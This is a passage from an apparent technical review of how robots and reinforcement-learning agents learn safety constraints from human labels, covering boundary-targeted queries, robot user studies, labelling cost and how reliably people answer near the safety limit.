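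Chirra and colleagues describe an asymmetry between underestimating and overestimating cost in systems that label the agent's own behaviour. If the model underestimates the cost of some behaviour, the agent tries it and the new labels correct the mistake, but if the model overestimates the cost, the agent avoids the behaviour and never produces the trajectories that would reveal the error. Without intervention, such a system should gradually come to forbid too much.

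Chirra and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis to explain why RLSF's policies became overly cautious when it kept only the labels from about the last two rounds. Discarding older labels would introduce errors in both directions, but only the underestimates would be corrected. They also loosened the threshold by hand on a task where RLSF was too strict, which improved performance. This let the agent enter more of the places that the model wrongly classified as unsafe, but loosening the threshold too far may lead the agent to break the true constraint.

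The self-correction works only if the labeller sees the trajectory that exposes the mistake. Suppose the agent starts driving fast on wet roads because the model allows it. A random sample of its trajectories will soon include one of these drives, but a straddle rule would keep skipping them because their scores are still −2. Combining the agent's own exploration with strict boundary targeting could therefore prevent dangerous errors from being corrected. Outside a simulator, the agent also has to do something unsafe before the correction can begin.

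The usual reply is to set aside some queries for random or novel behaviour. If the model confidently misjudges 1% of behaviour, 300 random labels, a tenth of a budget of 3,000, have a 95% chance of including at least one such error. If it misjudges 0.1%, the same chance requires all 3,000. A modest random share therefore protects against common errors but not rare ones, which may include the worst accidents.

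Novelty sampling finds rare behaviour sooner only if that behaviour looks unfamiliar. The code that Chirra and colleagues use keeps only the signs of the products, so doubling every number in a state leaves its code unchanged. A state with double the distance and speed of a familiar one would therefore count as familiar. A finer code would not help with errors unrelated to unfamiliarity, such as those caused by a cost model that lacks the feature people care about.

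None of these experiments compares a mixed strategy with pure boundary targeting using the same number of labels, so the support for mixing is indirect. The strongest support comes from RLSF, where choosing queries by novelty outperformed choosing them by entropy. PbCRL combines randomly drawn trajectories with labels on current behaviour, but Li and colleagues did not vary the proportions or test a boundary-targeted version.

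Some evidence suggests that the objection is less serious than it sounds. Qiu and colleagues scored their constraints over the whole space, which would have revealed a large region of confident error, and found 11 mistakes in 2,500 points. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) includes a more direct check, although its boundary is the tie between two options and not a safety threshold. It compares a rule called Boundary Lookahead with random queries and with mutual information (information gain) in simulation. Boundary Lookahead improved predictions for nearly tied pairs, as expected. It also kept its advantage on the easiest pairs, where the gap between options is large, while mutual information did worse than random queries on those pairs.

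If choosing queries near the boundary left confident errors elsewhere, those errors should have appeared on the easy pairs. The system also learns a forward model, for which random queries should give the broadest coverage. Boundary Lookahead matched random queries on the forward model's accuracy, while queries chosen by mutual information did worse. However, Boundary Lookahead's score includes a mutual-information component, so it does not target only the boundary.

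## Robot studies with human participants

A query near the safety limit is harmless with a simulated labeller, but on a physical robot somebody may have to run the trajectory before anyone can judge it, which can cause the harm that the constraint should prevent. Researchers who work with robots and people therefore tend to avoid some of the queries that would be best in theory. None of the studies below uses human answers to compare boundary-targeted queries with generic uncertainty sampling, but they show where researchers aim queries when a fall or collision is possible, and how many labels people then have to give.

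### How much danger a selection rule accepts

If the cost model's errors are normally distributed, a trajectory with estimated cost $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ is unsafe with probability $\Phi(\mu/s)$. A person who tried 30 queries exactly on the estimated threshold could therefore expect about 15 unsafe runs. With $\kappa=2$, the straddle rule can also select trajectories almost two standard deviations past the threshold, where the probability approaches 98%.

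Two studies of walking machines reduce this risk with a filter. Before the selection rule scores the candidates, the computer discards every trajectory that fails the test

$$\mu(\tau)-\lambda\,s(\tau)<0.$$

The filter limits the chance that a query is unsafe to $\Phi(\lambda)$. With $\lambda=-2$, it is the same as conservative enforcement with $\beta=2$, and the limit is 2%. With $\lambda=2$, it admits the whole undecided region. The two studies used $\lambda=0.45$ and $\lambda=-0.5$, which give limits of 67% and 31%. In the earlier example with five trajectories, the filter keeps A, B and E and discards C and D at both values. This rules out C, which the straddle rule and information gain had both selected, but leaves B, which is also undecided.

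### Exoskeleton gaits that people never want to repeat

*ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) used the looser filter. Three people without disabilities walked in Atalante, a motorised lower-body exoskeleton designed for people with paraplegia. The gaits varied in step length, step duration, pelvis roll and pelvis pitch, which gave 1,750 possible combinations. Each person tried 40 of them, 30 to train the model and 10 to check its predictions, and did not know when the check began.

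The person rated each gait very bad, bad, neutral or good, and could also say whether it was better than the previous one. "Very bad" meant that the gait felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that the person never wanted to repeat it. The line between "very bad" and "bad" therefore acts as the threshold, although it mixes safety with comfort.

At each step, the algorithm drew 500 gaits at random, filtered out those most likely to be very bad, and queried the remaining gait with the largest information gain about the person's preferences. This is generic uncertainty sampling within the region the filter allows. The filter is optimistic, since it admits gaits that are somewhat more likely than not to be very bad. Li, Tucker and colleagues accept this because an occasional bad gait, which methods for safe exploration would rule out, is tolerable in their setting.

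Most predictions in the check were within one category of the person's rating. This standard is lenient, because a model that always predicted "neutral" would meet it for every gait except the very bad ones. To spare the participants, the check left out gaits that the model predicted to be very bad. It could therefore reveal unsafe gaits that the model classed as acceptable, but not acceptable gaits that it classed as unsafe, which are the other half of the constraint gap. The study did not test a second query rule with people for comparison, and the paper does not report how long the sessions took.

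All three participants disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll or pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. One person's labels may therefore be poor evidence of another's constraint, and each new wearer could have to repeat much of the labelling.

### Tuning a robot's safety filter

In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) applied the stricter value to a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. A controller changed the robot's speed and direction when it came too close to an obstacle, and four settings determined how cautious the controller was. Settings derived from theory guarantee safety under worst-case errors in the robot's camera and movements. With those settings, the simulated robot stayed safe but stopped making progress towards its goal.

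A user searched a grid of 13,310 combinations of settings by watching three runs at a time, comparing them and labelling each one safe or unsafe. The user completed 30 rounds in simulation, seven in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass, for a total of 120 runs, 30 of them on the physical robot. The paper refers only to "the user" and does not report how many people took part or how long the process took.

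The algorithm used Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of preferences from the model and runs the settings that would be best under those preferences. It chose queries for good performance, with the filter steering them away from danger, and did not target the boundary or uncertainty in general. The final settings took the robot between the obstacles in simulation, in the laboratory and on grass. The only baseline was the worst-case controller, so the result supports learning the settings from a person but doesn't show that this way of choosing queries is better than another.

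In this study, a run that the user labelled unsafe was undesirable but not catastrophic. Every combination with positive settings kept some protection against errors, and the robot's commanded speed never exceeded 0.3 metres per second. A filter that admits queries with a 31% chance of being unsafe might not be justified for a faster or heavier robot.

### Corrections that people time themselves

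Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, let people decide when to give feedback. Their robot uses model predictive control (MPC), so it plans a short movement, carries out the first step, then plans again. While it moves, a person can push it or press a key for a direction such as "up" or "left". The algorithm uses only the direction, so people don't have to judge how large the correction should be.

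The constraint is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights $\theta$, and the algorithm keeps a set of weights that could still be correct. Each correction cuts this set in two ways:

1. People normally intervene before the robot reaches the limit, since steering a car after a crash is useless. The algorithm assumes that the planned movement is still safe and removes any weights under which it would be unsafe.
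2. A correction should improve the plan by the person's own standards. The algorithm removes any weights under which the correction would increase

$$J(\tau)-\gamma\ln\big(-C_\theta(\tau)\big),$$

where $J$ measures how badly the plan performs the task and $\gamma$ sets the importance of the safety term. That term grows without limit as the cost approaches zero from the safe side, so near the boundary the formula attributes a correction mainly to safety.

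The robot then adopts the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. The next correction cuts through this centre and, according to the paper's theorem, removes at least $1/r$ of the set's volume, where $r$ is the number of weights. With ten weights, 66 corrections would be enough to reduce the volume to a thousandth. In a test with simulated corrections, random weights from the remaining set worked almost as well as the centre, much as random points did in the earlier example of the line.

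Fifteen people tried the method. In one game, they taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate whose position was not given to the controller. They succeeded in 89% of trials, with an average of 15.7 corrections. In a second game, they taught a simulated arm to reach through a slot, and again succeeded in 89% of trials, with an average of 16.5 corrections. The same people then taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it. They succeeded in 84% of trials, with an average of 6.9 corrections.

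These averages leave out the failed trials. If every failure on the real arm had used the maximum of 15 corrections, the average would rise to about eight. Success on that task meant getting more than 50 grams of water into the sink, so a run that spilled some water could still count as a success. The comparisons with other learning methods used only simulated corrections.

In this study, people intervene when they feel the robot is getting too close to the limit, so feedback gathers near the constraint boundary even though the robot does not select queries. This is similar to boundary targeting, but someone has to watch the whole time. The algorithm also learns nothing from movement that the person leaves uncorrected, although this is evidence too, since an attentive person who does not intervene probably finds the movement acceptable.

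People also give feedback only in the places the task takes the robot. All the targets in the drone game were above the gate, so people mostly corrected the drone as it approached the top edge. The learned boundary matched that edge but not the bottom one, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if given a target below the gate.

A correction in the wrong direction can permanently remove the true weights from the set. So can a late correction, because the first cut assumes that the plan was still safe. Xie and colleagues identify mistaken corrections as the main reason for failed trials, and suggest making each cut more tolerant or screening out suspicious corrections first.

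### Stopping a video when the flight looks unsafe

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler judgement, in which a person watches a video of a drone and stops it when the flight becomes unsafe. One of the researchers supplied all the labels. In the first experiment, this researcher watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. In the second, the researcher watched 100 simulated flights around furniture in a realistic copy of a real room and stopped 52.

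A stop reveals more than a safety label for the whole flight because it shows when the flight reached the person's limit. The system gives each new state a score, which is its distance from the nearest stopped state minus its distance from the nearest state in a safe flight. A low score is a warning sign. To decide how low is too low, the system uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error rates by ranking past examples:

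1. Score each of the $N$ stopped states as if it were new, using the other $N-1$ stopped states.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. Put the alarm level at position $\lceil(1-\varepsilon)(N+1)\rceil$ in the list, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable share of missed failures.

A future failure of the same controller is about equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking, so on average the alarm misses at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of failures. In the furnished room, the original controller failed in 52% of flights, and the researchers wanted at most 5% of all flights to fail without warning. They therefore set $\varepsilon$ to $0.05/0.52$, or 9.6%, which puts the alarm level at the 48th of the 52 scores.

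The guarantee covers only unsafe behaviour that the alarm misses. An alarm that rang constantly would satisfy it, so false alarms on safe flights need to be measured separately. In the gate experiment, the average share of missed failures stayed within the chosen limit for every image encoding, but some encodings caused many more false alarms than others.

Feldman and colleagues showed whatever the controller happened to do instead of selecting videos for labelling, so their method needs many videos when failures are rare. With $N$ stops, the smallest $\varepsilon$ that the method can guarantee is $1/(N+1)$, so a 5% limit takes at least 19 stops and a 1% limit takes 99. At the failure rate in the gate experiment, 19 stops require about 84 videos. If the controller failed once in a hundred flights, 19 stops would require about 1,900 videos.

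Boundary-targeted queries could find failures sooner, but they would undermine the guarantee, which requires the stopped flights to be a random sample of the controller's failures. A selection rule would over-represent some kinds of failure. A designer could use targeted queries to learn a better score and a separate random sample to set the alarm level, but this would require more labels.

For the furnished room, the researchers built a new controller that switches to following a past safe flight when its plan would trigger the alarm. They flew it 30 times in the real room, five on each of six routes. It passed higher over the table and stayed out of the ladder, and its scores mostly stayed on the safe side of the alarm level. The original controller flew these routes only in simulation, and the paper reports no new human labels for the real flights.

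In a simulated test with automatic collision labels, labelling one controller's behaviour did not reveal every danger. Forbidding the original controller to enter the alarm region reduced collisions only from 52% to 32%, because it began to hit the corners of obstacles, which had not been labelled as dangerous. Switching to past safe flights reduced collisions to 14%.

### Judging behaviour that never happened

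Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid performing the queries by inventing them. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a dynamics model, which predicts what will happen after each action. It then searches for the imagined trajectory with the highest value of

$$Q(\tau)+w\log p(\tau),$$

where $Q$ is the selection rule's score and $p$ is the trajectory's probability under the dynamics model. If the weight $w$ is too small, people may not understand what they are looking at. If it is too large, the method produces only ordinary behaviour.

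ReQueST uses four scores in turn, which favour ensemble disagreement, high predicted reward, low predicted reward and novelty. The first is generic uncertainty sampling, and the third is meant to find dangerous behaviour, which is acceptable because nothing happens outside the model. None of the four includes a safety threshold, but a designer could substitute the straddle score for $Q$ and query both sides of the boundary. Reddy and colleagues tested the method only with simulated users.

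Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested this approach with human contractors, although the agent was simulated. The agent had to collect apples from a platform without falling off. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the platform to provide data for the dynamics model. In each round, one contractor then watched short clips generated by this model and drew a curve for each, called a reward sketch, rating every moment from −1 to 1. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near the edge.

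The first 500 clips came from random actions. Of the next 200, half had the highest rewards that the model could find and half had the lowest. This second set therefore targeted the extremes, where the model might be badly wrong, rather than the boundary or the cases where the model was uncertain.

Training with ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, in which the agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. All the falls during ReQueST training happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three. The number of apples eaten stopped rising after about 250 sketches, so much of the sketching may have been unnecessary.

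Most of the person-hours went into the dynamics model, with exploration taking 160 of the 170 hours and sketching the other ten. The sketching time is uncertain, because ten hours for 700 sketches is about 51 seconds each, but the paper also reports about 90 seconds per sketch, which would total 17.5 hours.

Imagined queries would be of little use if the dynamics model needed many accidents in its training data. Rahtz and colleagues tested whether it did by removing every unsafe trajectory from the exploration data and collecting new sketches. The agent was about as safe as before. The contractors could mark the approach to the edge as bad, so the data did not need to include a fall.

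For some hazards, there may be no nearly unsafe behaviour to label. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor is safe until its grip opens. Rahtz and colleagues suggest learning from dropped plastic cups in such cases. People in the pouring study took a similar precaution by teaching the arm with the pot's nozzle sealed, and they opened the nozzle only once they were satisfied with the movement.

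### Choosing a way round the danger

A simulator allows queries on both sides of the boundary. This matters because a learner restricted to behaviour already known to be safe got stuck on most tasks in the ACOL experiments. But the simulator has to reproduce whatever makes the behaviour unsafe. An exoskeleton user cannot judge from a simulation how a gait feels, and the user of the four-legged robot still needed 30 real runs after 90 simulated ones. Watching a screen may also make feedback less useful. People needed fewer than half as many corrections on the real arm as in the arm game. Xie and colleagues attribute this partly to a better view of the robot and partly to an easier constraint.

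Showing participants recorded video of a real robot adds no new danger, and a rule that selects queries near the boundary can search an archive of recordings as easily as any other collection of trajectories. But the archive contains only what robots have already done, so if earlier controllers kept well away from the safety limit, even the best available query may be far from the boundary.

Imagined behaviour removes that restriction but adds another source of error. A dynamics model has the least data about unusual behaviour, so a clip it generates may show a near miss where the real robot would crash. A person could label that clip correctly and the system would still learn the wrong constraint. Active selection increases this risk if it favours behaviour that the dynamics model predicts badly, and the plausibility term protects against this only if the model assigns such behaviour a low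 probability.

It is probably most efficient to ask about clearly dangerous behaviour using simulation or imagined clips, and to save physical runs for queries that pass a strict filter. Cosner and colleagues came closest to this by moving from simulation to the laboratory and then to grass, but they used the same filter throughout.

### What the labels cost

Label counts give only a rough comparison of the human effort involved. A reward sketch rates every frame in a clip, whereas each comparison carries little information, as Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*. Minutes would be a fairer measure, but only Rahtz and colleagues report them. The counts for corrections are averages per successful trial.

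| Study and task | Label type | Labels | Minutes | What the labels bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Tucker and colleagues: exoskeleton gaits | Four-level ratings, optional comparisons | 40 ratings from each of 3 people; comparisons not reported | Not reported | Most ratings predicted to within one level |
| Cosner and colleagues: walking between obstacles | Safety labels and comparisons | 120 safety labels, 90 of them in simulation; comparisons not reported | Not reported | Settings that let the robot pass between obstacles |
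| Xie and colleagues: drone game | Directional corrections | 15.7 | Not reported | Six successful flights in a row in 89% of trials |
| Xie and colleagues: arm game | Directional corrections | 16.5 | Not reported | Reaching through the slot without a collision in 89% of trials |
| Xie and colleagues: real pouring | Directional corrections | 6.9 | Not reported | More than 50 grams of water in the sink in 84% of trials |
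| Feldman and colleagues: flights through a gate | Stopping a video | 200 videos, 45 stopped | Not reported | An alarm that kept missed failures within the chosen limit on average |
| Feldman and colleagues: flights around furniture | Stopping a video | 100 videos, 52 stopped | Not reported | A more cautious controller, flown 30 times in the real room |
| Rahtz and colleagues: collecting apples | Reward sketches | 700 | 600 for sketching, plus 9,600 for exploring | 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training |

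## How reliably people answer when behaviour is close to the limit

People make most of their mistakes on close cases, and boundary-targeted queries are often close cases. Counting labels ignores this because it treats every answer as equally reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person shown two drives picks the safer one about 55% of the time if their costs differ by 0.2, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. The same percentages apply to safety labels if we replace the difference in cost with the distance to the threshold, so people label a drive with a true cost of −0.2 "safe" 55% of the time.

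The obvious remedy is to ask several people and take a majority vote. If each answer is independent and right with probability $p$, the majority is right 95% of the time after about

$$n\approx\frac{2.7\,p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

answers.

| Gap in cost | One answer is right | Answers for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1,080 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 270 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 43 |
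| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 2 | 88% | 3 |

Halving a small gap quadruples the number of answers needed. Stopping early reduces that number somewhat. If the system asks until one answer leads by 15, a gap of 0.2 takes about 136 answers on average, with the same 95% reliability. A drive exactly on the threshold would take 225 on average, and either answer would be equally likely to win.

### What one unreliable answer adds to a shared model

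In a cost model with shared parameters, an answer about one pair also gives information about others. Suppose 270 pairs of drives each differ by one second of tailgating, which adds 0.2 to the cost. Finding the safer drive in each pair separately would take 270 answers per pair, or 72,900 in total. If the model assumes that tailgating has the same weight in every pair, one answer per pair is enough, because the majority of those 270 answers shows with 95% reliability whether tailgating makes a drive less safe.

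How much a near tie teaches the model depends on why the pair is nearly tied. Two drives that differ only by one second of tailgating are nearly tied because they are almost the same. A drive with ten more seconds of tailgating can also be nearly tied with one that has enough extra hard braking to be about equally bad. If the weight on braking is already known, one answer about this second pair gives about a hundred times as much information about the weight on tailgating, because the difference in tailgating is ten times as large and information grows with its square.

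Zhao and Jun base their argument for near-tie queries on a shared linear model of this kind. When asked as comparisons, however, these queries only make the estimates of the weights more precise and do not locate the threshold.

### When mistakes become more common towards the boundary

The halving argument for a threshold on a line assumed error-free labels. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak work out how much of the advantage remains when the error rate rises towards the boundary. They compare a learner that chooses each query based on earlier answers with one that labels randomly chosen points. Their bounds are minimax, which means they describe the best any method can do on the hardest problem in a given class.

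For behaviours $x$ on a line with the threshold at $\theta$, they describe the noise with a number $\kappa\ge 1$:

$$\big|P(\text{labelled unsafe}\mid x)-0.5\big|\;\approx\;c\,|x-\theta|^{\kappa-1}.$$

With $\kappa=1$ the probability jumps at the threshold, as it would for a person with a firm limit who sometimes presses the wrong button. With $\kappa=2$ it passes through 50% in a straight line, as safety labels do under the Bradley–Terry formula. Castro and Nowak consider $\kappa=2$ the most likely case in practice, since errors in measuring the features would smooth out any jump. With larger values of $\kappa$, the probability stays close to 50% over a wider range.

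When $\kappa=1$, a learner can cope with mistakes by halving its belief instead of the interval:

1. Start by treating every position of the threshold as equally likely.
2. Query the behaviour at the median of the current belief.
3. If people are right 80% of the time, multiply the belief on the side that the answer favours by 1.6 and the belief on the other side by 0.4.
4. Repeat from the new median.

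If this procedure keeps its queries on a grid, 110 labels at 80% accuracy are guaranteed to bring the expected error in the threshold's position down to 0.01, whereas error-free halving needed seven. The error still shrinks exponentially with the number of labels, so making it ten times smaller takes only about 50 more.

That exponential advantage disappears as soon as $\kappa$ exceeds 1. With $n$ labels, the error of the active learner falls as $n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa-2)}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the error with random labels as $n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa-1)}$. "Error" here is the excess risk, the extra mistakes that the learner makes compared with one that knows the true threshold. In terms of labelling effort:

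| Noise near the threshold | Labels for a tenfold smaller error, chosen actively | Labels for a tenfold smaller error, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Jump ($\kappa=1$) | a fixed number more | 10 times as many |
| Straight line ($\kappa=2$) | 10 times as many | 32 times as many |
| Flatter ($\kappa=3$) | 22 times as many | 46 times as many |
| Very flat ($\kappa\to\infty$) | 100 times as many | 100 times as many |

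Excess risk gives little weight to mistakes on behaviours where people's answers are close to evenly split. With $\kappa=2$, halving the error in the threshold's position takes four times as many labels if the learner chooses its queries actively and eight times as many if they are chosen at random. Adding features increases both multiples but doesn't change the ratio between them. With five features, a fairly smooth boundary (two in Castro and Nowak's measure) and $\kappa=2$, reducing excess risk tenfold takes about 100 times as many labels with active choice and 316 times as many without it.

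In theory, then, inconsistent answers near the limit reduce the benefit of choosing queries but do not remove it. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) points out that these gains come from an algorithm that is given the noise parameters, but nobody learning a constraint from people would know $\kappa$ beforehand. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) explains that the learner should stop requesting labels in regions where two labels are almost equally good, but it can't reliably recognise those regions and may keep querying them. The theory also compares active choice only with labelling randomly chosen examples, so it doesn't show whether boundary-targeted queries work better than generic uncertainty sampling.

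### Questions that people find easy

A rule for selecting queries can account for how hard they are to answer. Suppose a car has to learn how fast to merge, between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Splitting the range in half means asking whether a person prefers 24.9 or 25.1. A correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but hardly anyone can feel the difference. The example comes from *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021), which gives a longer account of the work in *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019).

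One study compared information gain, which discounts questions the person would be unsure about, with volume removal, which selects questions only by how close their possible answers are to equally likely. Volume removal can therefore choose a pair of identical options.

Fifteen people judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and twelve judged a real robot arm. In each experiment, a person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced which question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three experiments. Fewer of these questions contained a pair that people could not tell apart, though this difference was statistically significant only in the simulations. In the simulations, people also saw the resulting behaviour and preferred what the robot had learned through information gain.

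The study was about rewards and had no safety limit. Volume removal is also a weak baseline because it favours questions whose options are tied. In simulations with artificial users, choosing questions by information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing them at random. The method also relies on a formula for how people choose, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's accuracy limits the approach.

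A request for a safety label can target the boundary and still be easy to answer. Suppose one drive's cost could be anywhere from 3 below the safety threshold to 3 above it, while another's is certainly within 0.1 of the threshold. The model predicts about a 50% chance that each drive is safe, but a person will probably find the first one clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Selecting by information gain would favour the first drive, and the answer would show which side of the threshold it is on. As the model improves, these easy questions run out and the hard ones remain. In the artificial-user simulations, too, information gain prevented the most wrong answers in the early questions.

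People also take longer to answer hard questions. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), ten people taught a kitchen robot, either by comparing two trajectories or by watching one and typing a remark such as "move farther from the stove". Typing took 11.3% less time per query on average. Hirota and colleagues attribute this to people having to watch more when comparing and hesitating over near-equal pairs. Still, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, while six found typing convenient.

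A further study with ten people compared information gain with random selection for the typed remarks. Survey scores were 8.31% higher with information gain, but people's ratings of the resulting behaviour did not improve significantly. For each method, each person saw 20 trajectories from the same set of 32, so the two methods must have shown many of the same ones.

### Pairs that are too different

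Under Bradley–Terry, a larger gap always makes an answer more reliable. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume instead that people also become unreliable when two options have too little in common. Their model places the person's ideal behaviour at a point $w$ in the space of features, and the error in judging an option grows with its squared distance from that point:

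$$P(p\text{ preferred to }q)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w-q\rVert^2-\lVert w-p\rVert^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\lVert w-q\rVert^4+\lVert w-p\rVert^4}}\right).$$

Suppose two options lie at equal distances on either side of a midpoint, and the ideal lies on the same line, one unit from the midpoint. Let $\sigma_0=0.5$, and scale the ordinary formula so that the two formulas agree when each option is one unit from the midpoint.

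| Distance of each option from the midpoint | Right answers, Bradley–Terry | Right answers, Nadagouda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 63% |
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 63% |

In this model, a cautious drive and a reckless one are easy to rank despite the large difference between them, because the cautious one is close to the ideal. Pairs are hard to rank when both drives are far from the ideal in different ways, such as when one tailgates and the other brakes violently. These pairs are also the near ties that seemed so informative for a shared model, so if people do behave this way, part of that benefit is lost.

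The accompanying algorithm builds its own pairs by centring each on the current estimate of the ideal, separating the options along the most uncertain direction, and searching for the spacing at which the answer should be most reliable. It did well on synthetic data and in tuning a simulated wheeled robot. On one person's recorded preferences for text summaries, a version restricted to the existing pairs performed nearly as well as a full search and took much less time. These tests support the algorithm, but Nadagouda and colleagues ran no new study to check whether people are less reliable when the two options are very different.

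### "About equal", "not sure" and slow answers

Forcing a choice on a near tie produces a label even when the person has no opinion. Bıyık and colleagues add a third option, "about equal", governed by the smallest difference $\delta$ that a person notices. For a cost gap $g$, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{right})=\sigma(g-\delta),\qquad P(\text{wrong})=\sigma(-g-\delta),$$

and "about equal" takes the rest. With $\delta=1$, the value in their simulations, and a gap of 0.2, 31% of answers are right, 23% are wrong and 46% are "about equal". Wrong answers have halved from 45%. But among the people who do choose, only 57% are right, hardly better than the original 55%, and a reliable majority still takes about 230 queries instead of 270. The option removes many bad labels and almost as many good ones.

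An "about equal" option is useful mainly because choosing it is evidence of a small gap between two behaviours. That answer doesn't show how close either one is to the threshold. The equivalent answer for a safety label is "not sure", which would suggest that the behaviour is close to the limit. A system that records these abstentions could hold such behaviours back without collecting hundreds of labels on each. Discarding them would lose evidence about the behaviours near the limit. Some people may press "not sure" to finish faster, so a designer would want to check how often each labeller uses it.

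Response times carry similar evidence without another button. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for the two options drifts randomly until it reaches a barrier at $+a$ or $-a$. If $g$ is the strength of the preference, the average decision time is

$$\frac{a}{g}\tanh(ag).$$

With $a=0.5$, the model gives the same choice probabilities as the formula used here. A choice with a gap of 0.2 takes 99.7% as long as an exact tie, so timing barely separates the two. A choice with a gap of 4 takes 48% as long and one with a gap of 6 takes 33%, although people choose correctly at least 98% of the time in both cases. Timing therefore helps most where the choices are no longer informative. This matches the paper's analysis, in which timing adds little for weak preferences and much more for strong ones.

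That makes it a poor tool for locating the threshold, but it may be useful for measuring how bad a pile-up is, which is hard to learn from ordinary comparisons. The published tests simulate learning on three existing datasets. They also rely on the assumption that the time a person needs to take in the question is constant, which seems doubtful for videos of different lengths.

### Slips and real disagreement

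Majority votes work because slips cancel out, but they can't resolve disagreement about where the limit is. Suppose 100 people label one drive and 60 call it safe. They might all share one limit but waver, each with a 60% chance of answering "safe". Or 60 might have a limit that allows the drive and 40 a limit that forbids it, with nobody wavering. The labels look the same in both cases, and two randomly chosen people agree about 52% of the time.

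People may disagree about a drive because they waver or because they have firm but different limits. Asking the same people again, after they have had time to forget their first answer, would show which explanation is right. If they waver, they would repeat their earlier answer 52% of the time. If their limits are firm, they would always repeat it. Collecting more labels from new people can't distinguish between the two explanations. About 65 labels would identify the majority view with 95% reliability, but 40% of people would still consider the drive unsafe.

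An overall agreement rate doesn't help much either. If people agree completely on 95% of behaviours and at the 52% rate on the rest, overall agreement is high, at 97.6%, but all the disagreement is in the 5% that boundary-targeted queries would select. A team that switches from random to boundary-targeted queries should therefore expect measured agreement to fall, even if its labellers are as careful as before.

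Disagreement also changes which part of Castro and Nowak's theory applies. If three people firmly require gaps of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds to the car in front, each person separately is a case of $\kappa=1$, and repeated halving finds each limit to within 1/128 of the range in seven labels, or 21 in total. Pooling the answers of many such people makes the share of "unsafe" labels change gradually as the gap shrinks, as it would for one person who wavers. The slower rates then apply, and the result is a single average limit that may not match any one person's. Recording who gave each label avoids this and takes almost no extra work.

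Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study a more favourable kind of disagreement, in which people want different things but share one safety limit. Each person's reward is a personal part minus a penalty $K$ for every unsafe step. If $K$ is large enough, everyone ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. For trajectories of 100 steps with personal rewards between −1 and 1 per step, $K$ has to exceed 200. A single model trained on unlimited comparisons then also scores every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

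Lin and Brown prove that when people disagree about some pairs, the model's ranking will completely match one group's if that group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons. With ten trajectories, the required share is between 50% and 90%, depending on how far apart the disputed trajectories are in the group's own ranking. They also trained a model on simulated preferences in which the majority contributed ten times as much data as the others. The model still ranked safe trajectories above unsafe ones, but it overrated what the majority liked.

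Their favourable result depends on everyone having the same list of unsafe actions. If people disagree about the limit itself, their answers to borderline pairs become inconsistent too, and the theorem about the largest group applies to safety. The constraint near the boundary would then depend on who did the most labelling. These studies don't show how often this happens with real safety labels, because Lin and Brown simulated their crowd and the user studies asked about preferences. The three wearers in the exoskeleton study disagreed about step length and duration, which is slight evidence that people might also disagree about safety limits.

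### What the remedies cost

Repeat labels correct for slips, and the first table shows how many are needed. They are most useful for a behaviour that many decisions depend on, such as a reference case for comparisons. Otherwise, it is usually better to label different behaviours and combine the labels through the shared model, provided the model is roughly right.

Experts are worth paying for if they answer more consistently. If an expert perceives differences twice as sharply, a gap of 0.2 is as easy for them to judge as a gap of 0.4 is for an ordinary rater, and 67 of their answers are as informative as 270 ordinary ones. The expert is then worth up to four times the ordinary price per label. Google used experts for borderline content in one of the experiments in the next section. When people disagree about where the limit is, though, using experts mainly replaces the crowd's limit with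 the experts' own. Driving instructors, for example, might agree closely with each other but be stricter than the people who will ride in the car.

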